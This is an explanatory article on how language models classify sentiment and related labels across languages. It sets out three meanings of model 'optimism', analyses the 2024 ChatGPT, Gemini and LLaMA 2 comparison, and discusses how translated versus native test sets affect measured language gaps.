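# How well language models classify sentiment and other text across languages, and why some lean positive or overconfident

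## Sentiment labels, language resources and three meanings of "optimistic"

Sentiment classification means labeling a text as positive, negative or, in many schemes, neutral, according to the attitude it expresses. Companies use it on reviews and customer messages, and researchers use it on tweets, speeches and survey answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. They learn to predict the next word by training on huge amounts of text, and they can label messages in dozens of languages without being trained specifically for that task. The same model usually makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Its language gap is the difference between its accuracy in English and its accuracy in another language on the same task.

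Some models also have a reputation for optimism. A 2024 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA 2 in ten languages found that LLaMA 2 leaned towards positive ratings. Whether scarce data explains such a lean depends on definitions, because "optimistic" can mean at least three different faults and "scarce data" can mean two different things.

### Labels and tasks

The simplest scheme has two classes, positive and negative. NollySenti, a set of film reviews in four African languages, uses this scheme. *AfriSenti* (2023) adds a neutral class because tweets often express no clear attitude. It contains more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, labeled by native speakers.

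A rating scale replaces the classes with a number. *Connecting the Unconnected* (2025), which surveyed about 100 people in Kathmandu on their internet access, converted a model's output into a score from -1 to 1. Scores below 0 counted as negative, scores above 0 as positive and scores very close to 0 as neutral. The number of people counted as neutral therefore depends on the cutoff chosen for "very close". The score was based on the model's confidence in its label, so a 0.9 meant high confidence in the label "positive", not that the respondent felt strongly positive.

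Adding or dropping the neutral class can change which model looks best. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, tested several models on 1,274 Turkish shopping reviews. With three classes, Qwen3 32B, a general-purpose language model, labelled 77.3% of them correctly, while a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such reviews labelled 83.7% correctly. When they removed the neutral reviews, Qwen3 32B scored 90.8% and the smaller model 90.4%.

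Several related tasks work in the same way, with other labels:

- Topic classification asks what a text is about, for example politics, sports or health.
- Intent classification asks what a user wants done. One African-language test has 40 intents, among them freezing a bank account and playing music.
- Inference presents two sentences and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "The kitchen closed at nine" contradicts "We ordered dinner there at ten".
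- Toxicity classification asks whether a text is harmful, sometimes with a further split between abuse and hate speech.

### Classifying from a prompt

A chatbot classifies a message by continuing a text. The user supplies an instruction, the possible labels and the message, and the model generates the label. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) used such prompts in *AfroBench*, a test collection for 64 African languages. In one prompt, they ask whether a statement has "a Neutral, Positive or Negative sentiment" and end with "Labels only". The instruction is in English, and the tweet is in a language such as Hausa.

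That prompt is zero-shot, because it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts some labelled texts before the one to classify. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which set out these terms for GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples. The examples are part of the input and don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they don't carry over to the next prompt.

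Examples help most where the labels are hard to explain. One Yoruba tweet in the African tests calls Igbo people brainless. Its correct label is "hate" because it targets an entire ethnic group. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "abuse" when given only the instruction and "hate" after five examples. Ojo and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Five examples raised its hate-speech score from 63.5 to 69.3, while its sentiment score barely changed (62.6 to 62.3). Examples can also lower performance, as when Gemini's average over all the tasks dropped from 56.2 to 49.9.

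### Classifying with a fine-tuned encoder

An encoder is a smaller language model that turns a text into a list of numbers and generates no text at all. Its training has two stages. In pretraining, developers hide words in a large body of ordinary text and adjust the weights until the model can fill the gaps. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer that computes one score per label, then train the model on labelled texts so that the correct label scores higher. A standard formula, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

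$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of label $k$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for positive, neutral and negative become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The encoder's answer is "positive" and its confidence is 0.67.

Multilingual encoders use one set of weights for all their languages, so training on labelled English can improve their labelling of Hindi too. The best-known, XLM-R, dates from 2019. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) pretrained a newer encoder on text in more than 1,800 languages. But pretraining on a language does not guarantee that a fine-tuned classifier will work in it. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) describes a version of XLM-R whose documented sentiment training covers eight languages. The researchers applied it to text in English and seven languages outside that training,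 including Estonian and Slovak. The classifier may have worked well on Estonian, but nobody can tell without labelled Estonian texts.

Which method is more accurate depends on the language and the year. On the African tasks with training data, Ojo and colleagues found that the best prompted models of 2024 scored about 11.5 points below fine-tuned ones on average, but less than four points below on sentiment. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on emotion labels in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. The three best zero-shot systems scored within about one point of encoders fine-tuned on the same datasets, although the tests were too small to rule out a difference of four or five points. All five languages have plenty of text, so the result provides little evidence about Hausa.

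Two of those three systems were decision models, which several companies released in autumn 2026. A decision model is a language model fine-tuned to return a probability for each option of a question, so its output looks like an encoder's even when it hasn't been trained on the task. Encoders remain attractive partly because they are cheap to run. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), they matched or beat prompted chatbots on four English tasks while costing much less and responding faster.

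### Two kinds of scarcity

Both methods need a model that has already learned the language from ordinary, unlabelled text. Fine-tuning also needs labelled text. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it lacks either kind of text. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) separates these two shortages and adds a third, a lack of auxiliary help such as labels in a related language or a translation system. In practice, researchers use the term more loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) sorted papers that contained the term and found that more than a quarter were about tasks or subject areas with few labels, whatever the language.

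Hebrew and Wolof show that a language can be short of web text or labelled data without being short of both. Hebrew is well represented on the web, yet *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports no known inference dataset that people wrote and labelled in Hebrew. Ojo and colleagues put the available web text in Wolof at about 5 megabytes, against more than 2.4 gigabytes for Swahili, but Wolof has labelled test sets for topic, intent and inference. A chatbot will probably do better in Hebrew than in Wolof, but its performance on inference is easier to measure in Wolof.

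The usual scale for language resources comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues and using Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text. The table takes its language counts from *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026), which restates the scale.

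| Class | Name | Unlabelled text | Labelled data | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Virtually none | Dahalo | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some | Almost none | Cherokee | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Some | A few sets | Zulu | 19 |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence | Too little | Hebrew | 28 |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Close to class 5 | Less than class 5 | Hungarian | 18 |
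| 5 | The Winners | Abundant | Abundant | Spanish | 7 |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages in the count and about a billion speakers. A single class number is convenient, but it combines the shortages of labelled and unlabelled text. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) point out in *BYOL* that the classification also predates today's language models. They instead sort languages by the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text: up to 5 million words is extreme-low, up to 2 billion low, up to 100 billion mid, and anything above that high. These tiers are more current, but they measure only the amount of web text, so a language can move up without gaining any labelled sentences.

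### Three faults called optimistic

Positive skew is a tendency to label or rate text as more positive than human readers do. In the Turkish test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive. Karakaş and Şimşek did not test English reviews for comparison, so the skew could come from the model, the prompt or the way people write about purchases rather than from Turkish.

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the share of right answers. A model that is 90% confident on average and right 80% of the time is overconfident by ten points. Overconfidence can grow when a model is used in another language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8.

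A test is optimistic when it gives an inflated score, meaning a measured accuracy higher than the model would reach on real text in the language. Where labelled data is scarce, the cheapest remedy is to translate an English test, but translated sentences tend to be simpler and closer to English than what a native speaker would write. Du and colleagues gave their models the same inference items in two translations. The models got 81.2% right in the human translation and 87.1% in one produced by a language model. Training on test items also inflates scores, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a paper on Icelandic, notes that these items often end up in training data.

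An invented example shows that each fault can occur alone. A diner in Mombasa writes in Swahili: "The fish was good, but we waited an hour for it." Swahili readers call the review neutral. Three models label this review and 99 others by Swahili speakers, and each gets 70 of the 100 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for the fish review | Positive | Negative | Negative |
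| Confidence in that label | 55% | 95% | 50% |
| Correct labels, out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average confidence | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Errors too positive / too negative | 27 / 3 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| Accuracy its developer published | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Fault | Positive skew | Overconfidence | Inflated test score |

The pattern across all hundred texts shows in which sense each model is optimistic. The fish review alone can't show this, since any model mislabels some texts. Nearly all of Model A's errors are too positive, but its confidence matches its accuracy and its published score is reliable. Model B errs equally in both directions, and its confidence is 20 points higher than its accuracy. Model C has neither problem, but its developer tested it on English reviews that a program had translated, where it scored 85%.

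A, B and C have the same accuracy on the diners' own reviews, so a language gap computed from it could not distinguish them. They also need different fixes. Scaling down B's confidence would not change any of its labels, and the same treatment would not correct A's lean. C needs a better test before anyone can identify other fixes.

A restaurant chain that sorts complaints with model A will record unhappy customers as satisfied, and a platform whose toxicity filter has B's fault will delete harmless posts that a person should have checked. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) envisions a South African system in which sentiment about government topics helps determine how much action officials take. A model that mislabels Sepedi or Setswana would mislead officials about what speakers of those languages want.

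## The 2024 comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaMA 2 in ten languages

The best-known evidence that LLaMA 2 is optimistic comes from a small study of deliberately awkward texts. In *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) asked four models, in ten languages, to rate how happy the writers of 20 short messages were, and compared the ratings with those of 62 people. They concluded that LLaMA 2 has an optimistic bias that is consistent across languages. Their results support that conclusion fairly well for the one small version of LLaMA 2 they ran, but can't support the further claim that models are optimistic because a language has little data.

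### Texts, prompt and settings

Most of the 20 texts combine something pleasant with something unpleasant. In one, the food was good but the writer spent the night in the bathroom. In another, the hotel room was dirty but the staff cleaned it quickly. Some are ironic, such as "Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season", and a few are easy, such as the single word "Excellent". Buscemi and Proverbio wanted texts that a program counting positive and negative words would misclassify, so a model that does badly on them may still do well on ordinary reviews.

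The languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Russian, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Software produced the translations and native speakers checked and corrected them, but the versions don't always describe the same event. In the English version, the writer is jaywalking to collect lottery winnings when a car hits them, while in the Italian and Polish versions they are using a pedestrian crossing. A waiter shoots someone dead in the German and Portuguese versions but only shoots at someone in the Russian one. "You don't look exactly like the pictures" becomes, in Japanese, a complaint that the person looks nothing like them, so a model that rates the Japanese version lower may be right.

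The four models were ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Gemini Pro and LLaMA 2 7B, which has seven billion weights and is the smallest of Meta's LLaMA 2 models. The researchers ran LLaMA 2 on their own PC, where the 13-billion and 70-billion versions crashed or took minutes to answer. They estimated that ChatGPT 3.5 has roughly 100 billion weights. The study therefore compared one small model with some much larger ones, and its result may not hold for the other LLaMA 2 models.

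Each prompt began "Rate the sentiment of the person writing this text" and set a scale from 1 (absolutely unhappy) to 10 (absolutely happy). The models had to write the number first, then an explanation. The paper gives this instruction only in English. The researchers added a message telling ChatGPT that it was a sentiment analyst, and they mention no such message for the other models. They kept the default settings, which for ChatGPT included a temperature of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Because answers vary from run to run, they repeated each question (ten times, judging by the Gemini results) and averaged the ratings.

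The 62 volunteers rated the same texts in their native languages without seeing what the models had answered.

### A model that answers about 8

The average ratings from the two ChatGPT models ranged from about 3 to 9, depending on the text. Gemini Pro followed a similar pattern but usually rated texts a little lower. LLaMA 2 averaged between 7 and 8.5 on every text. It gave 7.8 to "Restaurant recommended by a friend. I won't listen to him again". Its confidence intervals were mostly narrower than ChatGPT's, so these averages probably don't come from a mixture of very high and very low ratings.

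The volunteers used much more of the scale than LLaMA 2 did, and their averages were closer to those of the other three models. LLaMA 2 therefore rated the unhappy texts too high, which is positive skew. It also seems to have hardly responded to the texts at all, since it answered about 8 whatever the text was. On "Excellent", an 8 could even be too low.

Whether LLaMA 2's ratings can be made useful depends on which of these problems is the main one. If its 7s fell on the unhappiest texts and its 8.5s on the happiest, a user could rescale the ratings to make them useful. If they fell at random, no adjustment would help. A correlation between LLaMA 2's ratings and the volunteers' would largely show which is the case, but Buscemi and Proverbio don't report one.

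The volunteers noticed the sarcasm in the monsoon text. Both ChatGPT models and LLaMA 2 missed it and rated the writer as too happy, while Gemini's rating agreed with the volunteers' within the margin of error. But Gemini also rated some texts without any irony lower than people did, including a remark that whitewater rafting is not for everyone. Buscemi and Proverbio suggest that this general negativity partly explains Gemini's success with irony. That seems plausible, because a model that rates everything lower will sometimes be right about sarcastic praise without recognizing the sarcasm.

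Another ironic text praises the idea of eating where the neighborhood bullies hang out. ChatGPT and Gemini both handled it reasonably well, and Gemini's explanation mentioned the word "just" in "Just a great idea". This explanation is unreliable because Gemini wrote it after giving the rating, so it can't have influenced the rating, and the Spanish and French versions contain no equivalent of "just".

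### The normalized score

To compare languages, Buscemi and Proverbio calculated a score for each model in each language:

$$R_\ell = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{R_{s,\ell}}{\mu_s}, \qquad \mu_s = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} R_{s,\ell}$$

Here $S$ is the set of 20 texts and $L$ the set of ten languages. $R_{s,\ell}$ is the model's rating of text $s$ in language $\ell$, and $\mu_s$ is its average rating of that text over all the languages. The fraction is above 1 if the model rates the text as happier in this language than it does on average. $R_\ell$ averages these fractions over the texts, so a score of 1.05 in German means that the model's German ratings are, on average, 5% above its average ratings of the same texts.

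Two of the texts and two of the languages are enough to see how the score behaves. The ratings in this table are invented.

| | "Excellent" (English / Italian) | "I won't listen to him again" (English / Italian) | $R$ in English | $R$ in Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 9 / 7 | 3 / 2 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Accurate model | 9 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant model | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

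The uneven model's average for "Excellent" is 8, so its fractions for that text are 9/8 = 1.125 in English and 7/8 = 0.875 in Italian. For the complaint about the friend, the average is 2.5, and the fractions are 1.2 in English and 0.8 in Italian. Averaging over the two texts gives 1.16 for English and 0.84 for Italian.

The constant model answers 8 to everything, so all its fractions are 8/8 and it gets a perfect 1 in both languages. The accurate model, which distinguishes a happy writer from an unhappy one, also gets a perfect 1. LLaMA 2 was close to the constant model. Its scores barely differed between languages, which Buscemi and Proverbio attribute mostly to its tendency to answer around 8. Someone who saw only the normalized scores might pick LLaMA 2 as the most reliable multilingual model of the four.

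No choice of texts would fix this, because the score compares a model only with itself. For any text, the fractions average exactly 1 over the languages:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{R_{s,\ell}}{\mu_s} = \frac{\mu_s}{\mu_s} = 1$$

The model's ten language scores must therefore average 1 too, and a lean that is equally strong in every language cancels out. $R_\ell$ can show that a model rates German texts as happier than Italian ones, but not that it rates both too high.

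The score also gives more weight to disagreements about unhappy texts. In the table, the uneven model's two ratings of "Excellent" are two points apart, and the fractions differ by 0.25. Its ratings of the complaint are only one point apart, but the fractions differ by 0.4. A model that tends to give low ratings will show larger differences between languages for this reason alone. Gemini rated only slightly lower than the others, so this probably explains little of its variation.

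### Differences between the ten languages

The models disagreed about which languages sound happier, and none of them matched the volunteers.

| Rater | Relatively high ratings | Relatively low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | German, Polish, Russian | French, Italian, Japanese |
| ChatGPT 4 | German, Russian, Chinese | Spanish, Italian, Japanese |
| Gemini Pro | German, Chinese | Polish, Russian |
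| LLaMA 2 7B | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |
| Volunteers | Polish, Portuguese, Chinese | English, Russian |

Gemini's ratings varied the most from language to language. ChatGPT's ratings changed between versions, with Polish going from above average in 3.5 to slightly below average in 4. A company using ChatGPT to track customer satisfaction in Poland could have seen a drop caused only by switching versions.

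The volunteers' scores varied between languages at least as much as the models' did, so a difference between languages isn't necessarily a model error. Some of the variation may be real, since the translations differ and speakers of different languages may judge the same complaint differently, but much of it could be chance. With 62 volunteers and ten languages, there were about six per language on average. If individual ratings of a text typically fall about 2 points from the mean, the average of six people has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.8 points. Averaging over 20 texts removes only part of this error, because the same six people rated all of them. If the Polish volunteers tended to give high scores, for example, they would raise the Polish average for every text. Buscemi and Proverbio acknowledge that they have too few responses for a thorough analysis by language and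 that the volunteers may reflect the researchers' own social circle.

The repeated runs show how much a model's answers to these 20 texts vary, but they are little evidence of how it would classify other texts.

### Answers that Gemini's filter blocked

Gemini sometimes returned an error message instead of a rating. Google had given it a safety filter for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Users could adjust the filter or turn it off, but the researchers kept the default to test the models as most people would use them.

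The filter blocked the text about the waiter with the gun almost every time. For the text about the bullies, it blocked all ten runs in Japanese, none in Chinese, and only some in each of the other eight languages. Across all the texts, it intervened most often in Spanish and least often in French. Buscemi and Proverbio found no clear pattern in this.

The averages exclude blocked answers. That is reasonable for studying ratings, since an error message is not a low rating. But it means that Gemini's average for the bullies text includes Chinese but not Japanese, and that its average for the waiter text comes from a handful of answers and has a very wide confidence interval. It also makes Gemini look more useful than it is. The missing answers are mostly about violence and other unpleasant things, so a business using such a model to read complaints would miss some of the messages it most needs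 to see. A test of usefulness would have to count blocked answers as failures, or at least report their share alongside the ratings.

### Base model or chat model

Meta released LLaMA 2 7B in two versions, a base model and a chat model. It trained the base model only to predict the next word, then made the chat model by training the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Buscemi and Proverbio write only that they downloaded LLaMA 2 7B from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Their reference links to a page that offers the base model.

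The most natural reading of the paper is that it used the base LLaMA 2 model, but the link doesn't prove this. The paper's description of LLaMA 2 mentions fine-tuning on more than a million human annotations, which applies to the chat version, and the paper may cite the linked page only as a reference for the whole family.

If the study did use the base model, the finding means something different. In its guide *Llama 2*, Meta advises users to prompt a base model so that the expected answer is a natural continuation of the text. The study's prompt ends with the message to be rated, so after "Feeling like at home", a base model might well continue with another sentence of the review. If it did produce a number, that number might mostly reflect which ratings are common on the web. The 8s would then show that the model wasn't really doing the task, and they would be weak evidence that it was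 optimistic.

If the model tested was the chat version, its further training is a possible cause, because that training rewards agreeable answers. But according to Meta, the chat version works as expected only if the prompt contains particular markers around the instruction and the user's message, and the paper doesn't mention them. It also doesn't report how many of LLaMA 2's answers contained no usable rating, which would have helped distinguish the two cases.

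### No test of scarce data

All ten languages have plenty of text online, so the study can't show what happens in a language that doesn't. If anything, its results count against scarce data as the explanation for LLaMA 2's positive lean. Meta intended the model for use in English, had tested it only in English and listed other languages as out of scope, so if scarce data caused the lean, it should have been weakest in English. It was about as strong there as in the other nine languages. This evidence is weak, because it comes from one model that may not have been doing the task, but the study doesn't support the claim that scarce data makes models optimistic.

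The study also did not measure differences in accuracy between languages. The texts have no correct labels, only average ratings by a few people, so a rating of 6 where people say 5 is neither right nor wrong. The question is also slightly unusual because it asks about the writer's mood, while a sentiment classifier would only have to label the text. The remark about rafting may be a fair description by someone who is perfectly happy, or by someone who is miserable.

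### Follow-up work and newer models

A few months later, for *Large Language Models' Detection of Political Orientation in Newspapers* (2024), the same two researchers had two versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini rate 1,000 articles from 40 newspapers in 27 countries. One scale ran from -10 for the economic left to 10 for the right, and the other from -10 for libertarian to 10 for authoritarian. ChatGPT 4's ratings varied least between articles from the same newspaper, but, as with a model in the earlier study, this was probably because it kept giving the same answer, which was 0 on both scales for the vast majority of articles. Gemini Pro put most newspapers on the libertarian left, while Gemini Pro 1.5 put most of them on the authoritarian right. The models disagreed, but no experts had rated the individual articles, so the study couldn't determine which model was closest to the truth.

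Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues included low-resource languages in a later study, *Mind the Language Gap* (2025). They tested four models, including GPT-4o, for prejudice about age, sex, religion and similar matters, and counted how often each gave an unbiased answer. On average, the models did best in English and worst in Luxembourgish, which fits the idea that they are less dependable where data is scarce. Catalan, which the researchers also class as low-resource, fits it less well, because GPT-4o's result there was the second best of all 24 combinations of model and language. But GPT-4o had also translated the test questions, and the researchers think this may have given it an advantage. As in the sentiment study, they dropped answers they couldn't process, which made up more than a tenth of the answers in about one in seven sets of questions. The study measured prejudice, not sentiment,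 so it doesn't show whether a model rates Luxembourgish reviews too positively.

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play strategic games against each other and found that the outcomes depended on the model and the language. This is further evidence that language affects what models do, but it doesn't concern sentiment either.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the sentiment comparison, and an exact one is no longer possible. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* list. A later version no longer includes them among the upcoming shutdowns, and it recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement for most of the text models still listed. Meta now presents its Muse, Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, but not LLaMA 2. The 2024 ratings are therefore a poor guide to how a current chatbot would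 answer.

LLaMA 2 is easier to check because people can run it on their own computers. The paper prints all 20 texts in all ten languages, so anyone with copies of the base and chat models could give both the same prompts, count the unusable answers and see which one outputs 8.

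## Choosing the test texts and their labels

To measure a language gap, an evaluator needs labelled texts in English and in the other language. These can be native text, which people wrote separately in each language, or parallel items, which are the same texts in both. Native text is what a classifier will process in practice, but Hausa and English tweets differ in topic, length, the share of neutral tweets and how carefully people labelled them. A lower Hausa score may only mean that the Hausa test is harder. Parallel items remove most of these differences, but the score also depends on the translation.

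Most evaluators choose translation, because one set of labels can serve every language. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual test collections in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. Counting each language version of each dataset separately, they found that 56% of the versions were translations from English, 36% were native and the rest were partly adapted.

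Test texts can be written originally in each language or translated into it. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) contains native product reviews, and *AfriSenti* contains native tweets. For *NusaX* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022), people translated Indonesian comments and reviews into smaller languages of Indonesia. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added topic labels to sentences that professionals had already translated from English.

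| Dataset | Languages | Texts per language | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 6, all with plenty of data | 210,000 (5,000 for testing) | The reviewer's own star rating |
| *AfriSenti* | 14 African languages | 1,264 (Xitsonga) to 22,155 (Hausa) | Native speakers, usually three per tweet |
| *NusaX* | Indonesian, 10 local languages, English | 1,000 (400 for testing) | Carried over from Indonesian |
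| *SIB-200* | 205 | 1,004 (204 for testing) | Four English speakers, carried over from English |

### Native reviews and tweets

Star ratings are free labels assigned by the reviewers themselves, but the review text doesn't always contain enough information to predict them. When Keung and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on the English reviews, it predicted the exact rating of 56.5% of them from the body alone, and 63.3% when it also had the title and product category. Some of the errors from the body alone were therefore due to missing information rather than poor English comprehension.

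The researchers balanced the reviews only by star rating, so each rating makes up a fifth of every language's set. The average review has 208 characters in German and 151 in Spanish, and the Chinese reviews are mostly about books. The same kind of encoder, fine-tuned and tested on Chinese, got 51.4% right from the body alone, about five points below English. We can't tell from these figures whether the encoder is worse at Chinese or Chinese book reviews are harder to rate. The reviews are also tidier than what a shop receives, because the researchers dropped any review containing a word that appeared in fewer than 20 others, which probably removed a lot of typos and slang.

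Collecting tweets in African languages was harder. Twitter's language filter recognized only one of them, Amharic, so *AfriSenti* searched by location and by lists of common words. These searches sometimes returned too many neutral tweets, so it also searched for positive and negative words. A tweet found this way contains an explicit clue to its sentiment and may be easier to classify than an average one.

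The mix of labels still differs a lot between the languages, from fairly even in Hausa to very uneven in Nigerian Pidgin. A model that labels too many tweets positive loses little accuracy where most tweets are positive, but a lot where most are negative. That difference in accuracy would look like a language gap even if the model understood both languages equally well.

### Translated sentences and comments

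*SIB-200* had four native English speakers label the English sentences by topic, then applied their labels to the translations in the other 204 languages. This is reasonable for topics, because a competent translation of a sentence about football is still about football. But the sentences are unusually clear cases. Adelani and colleagues started with 2,009 and kept about half, removing sentences that fitted no topic, topics with few sentences, and the whole category "nature", which overlapped with science and geography and lowered their classifier's score. Testing on clear cases raises scores in every language. It can also make languages look more alike than they are, because a model that handles a language poorly may still recognize an obvious topic.

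*NusaX* reuses the sentiment labels of its Indonesian texts for their translations, which is riskier. Winata and colleagues told their translators to keep the sentiment of each text, and a second native speaker checked every translation. The researchers also deleted random words from 5% of the sentences to make sure the checkers were paying attention. Because the original texts are Indonesian, the reviews are about places and products familiar to speakers of Javanese or Balinese, whereas American reviews might cover unfamiliar ones.

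Using translations of the same texts makes the comparison between languages much cleaner. A large version of XLM-R, fine-tuned and tested in each language, scored 92.6 in English and 65.5 in Toba Batak (macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight). Topic and label mix can't explain this difference, because they are the same in both languages. But the English texts are translations too, so the model may score differently on reviews originally written by English speakers.

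### What translation does to sentiment, irony and politeness

Even a faithful translation can change how positive a text sounds. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that human and machine translators both move a text's vocabulary towards the level of sentiment usual in the target language. Machine translation also narrowed the range of meanings, especially among words about knowledge and certainty. "I suppose it was fine" is less positive than "It was fine", so if a translation drops "I suppose", the text becomes more positive but its label stays the same.

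Irony and strong feeling often depend on spelling and tone. Indonesian speakers stretch *kangen* ("miss") to *kangeeeen*, and Winata and colleagues first asked translators to preserve such spellings. The results could sound unnatural, and the team dropped the rule because it was hard to judge whether a translation matched the original's typography. Translation can also remove ambiguity that native readers face. *AfriSenti* gives two nearly identical Igbo tweets, one asking whether someone will ever talk sensibly and the other praising them for sometimes acting with great maturity. In speech, intonation distinguishes the insult from the compliment. A translator of the written tweets has to pick one reading, which makes the English version easier to classify than the Igbo.

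Translated test texts may also lack variation in politeness. Javanese has several speech levels, and speakers choose between them according to status, age and familiarity. An Indonesian restaurant review gives the translator little basis for choosing a level. If most translators choose the same one, the test can't show whether a model mistakes a very polite complaint for praise.

Comparisons of whole tests suggest that these losses depend on the content. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on a translated American knowledge test and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings agreed closely when the native test covered ordinary school subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well when it covered facts about Sweden (0.51). The Swedish test was also the only one without multiple-choice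 answers, which may explain part of the drop. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a paper on Chinese tests, cites an earlier finding that translated tests match local people's judgments less well than native tests do (a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.68). Sentiment probably resembles the local facts more than the school subjects, since it depends on how people in a place express themselves, though none of this evidence is about sentiment.

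### Human and machine translations of the same items

The inference items that Du and colleagues gave their models in two translations were part of a larger experiment. It used XNLI, the source of those items, and Belebele, which consists of questions about short passages. Both tests already had human translations, and the researchers also had a language model translate the English items. All 25 decision models answered each item in English, in the human translation and in the machine translation, with 100 items per test and language.

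| | English | Human translation | Machine translation | Gap with human translation | Gap with machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% | 10.0 | 4.1 |

Average accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of them. The difference was negligible in German but large in Tamil, where the gap on Belebele fell from 15.3 points with human translation to 6.2 with machine translation. Overconfidence also shrank, from 8.2 points to 2.4 on the Vietnamese inference items. Testing only on machine-translated text can therefore understate both the gap and the overconfidence.

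Du and colleagues suggest that the machine translations are easier for the models because they stay close to the English source. If so, the test partly measures how well a model understands Tamil that follows English phrasing. Asking a language model to write new Tamil items may not avoid this, because *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that text generated by such models has features typical of translations, especially in languages other than English. Training on translated text may also make models better at handling it. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), models trained on machine-translated text scored much higher on standard multilingual tests than models trained on native text, but those tests are a poor measure of how fluently a model writes.

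Another possible explanation is that some of the human translations are bad. The inference labels come from the English sentences, so a translator who turns "all" into "most" can make the official answer wrong. The score on the machine-translated text would then be more accurate. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because neither version is native text. Asking native speakers to answer both versions would help. If they often disagreed with the official answer in the human version but not in the machine one, the human translations would be the problem.

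The result also covers only two tests and one translating model, so it doesn't show that every machine translation is easy. In the full set of tasks, the models scored 5.3 points lower than in English on items that the datasets' creators had translated by machine, but only 0.6 points lower on items that Du and colleagues had translated with a language model. The two groups of items covered different tasks and languages, so the comparison is rough, but a poor machine translation could easily make a test harder. If an evaluator uses a current language model as translator, it is safer to assume that the measured gap is too small.

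### Disagreement between annotators

No model can be expected to get every label right if native speakers disagree about them. The *AfriSenti* researchers measured agreement with a version of the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and $k$ is the number of labels. Kappa is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree only as often as people picking labels at random. It was 0.66 for Hausa, 0.43 for Kinyarwanda and 0.20 for Oromo. With three labels, the Oromo figure means two annotators agreed on only about 47% of tweets. The researchers report severe quality problems in the Oromo labels, although a more experienced person then decided the final labels.

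For Hausa and Kinyarwanda, three people labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. If every tweet got at least two matching labels, these kappas mean that all three annotators agreed on 66% of the Hausa tweets and 43% of the Kinyarwanda ones, and that a single annotator matched the majority about 89% of the time in Hausa and 81% in Kinyarwanda. The best encoder in the *AfriSenti* tests scored 80.7 in Hausa and 70.6 in Kinyarwanda. Differences in label agreement could account for a good part of that ten-point gap, but the encoder also had over four times as many Hausa tweets to train on, which may have contributed.

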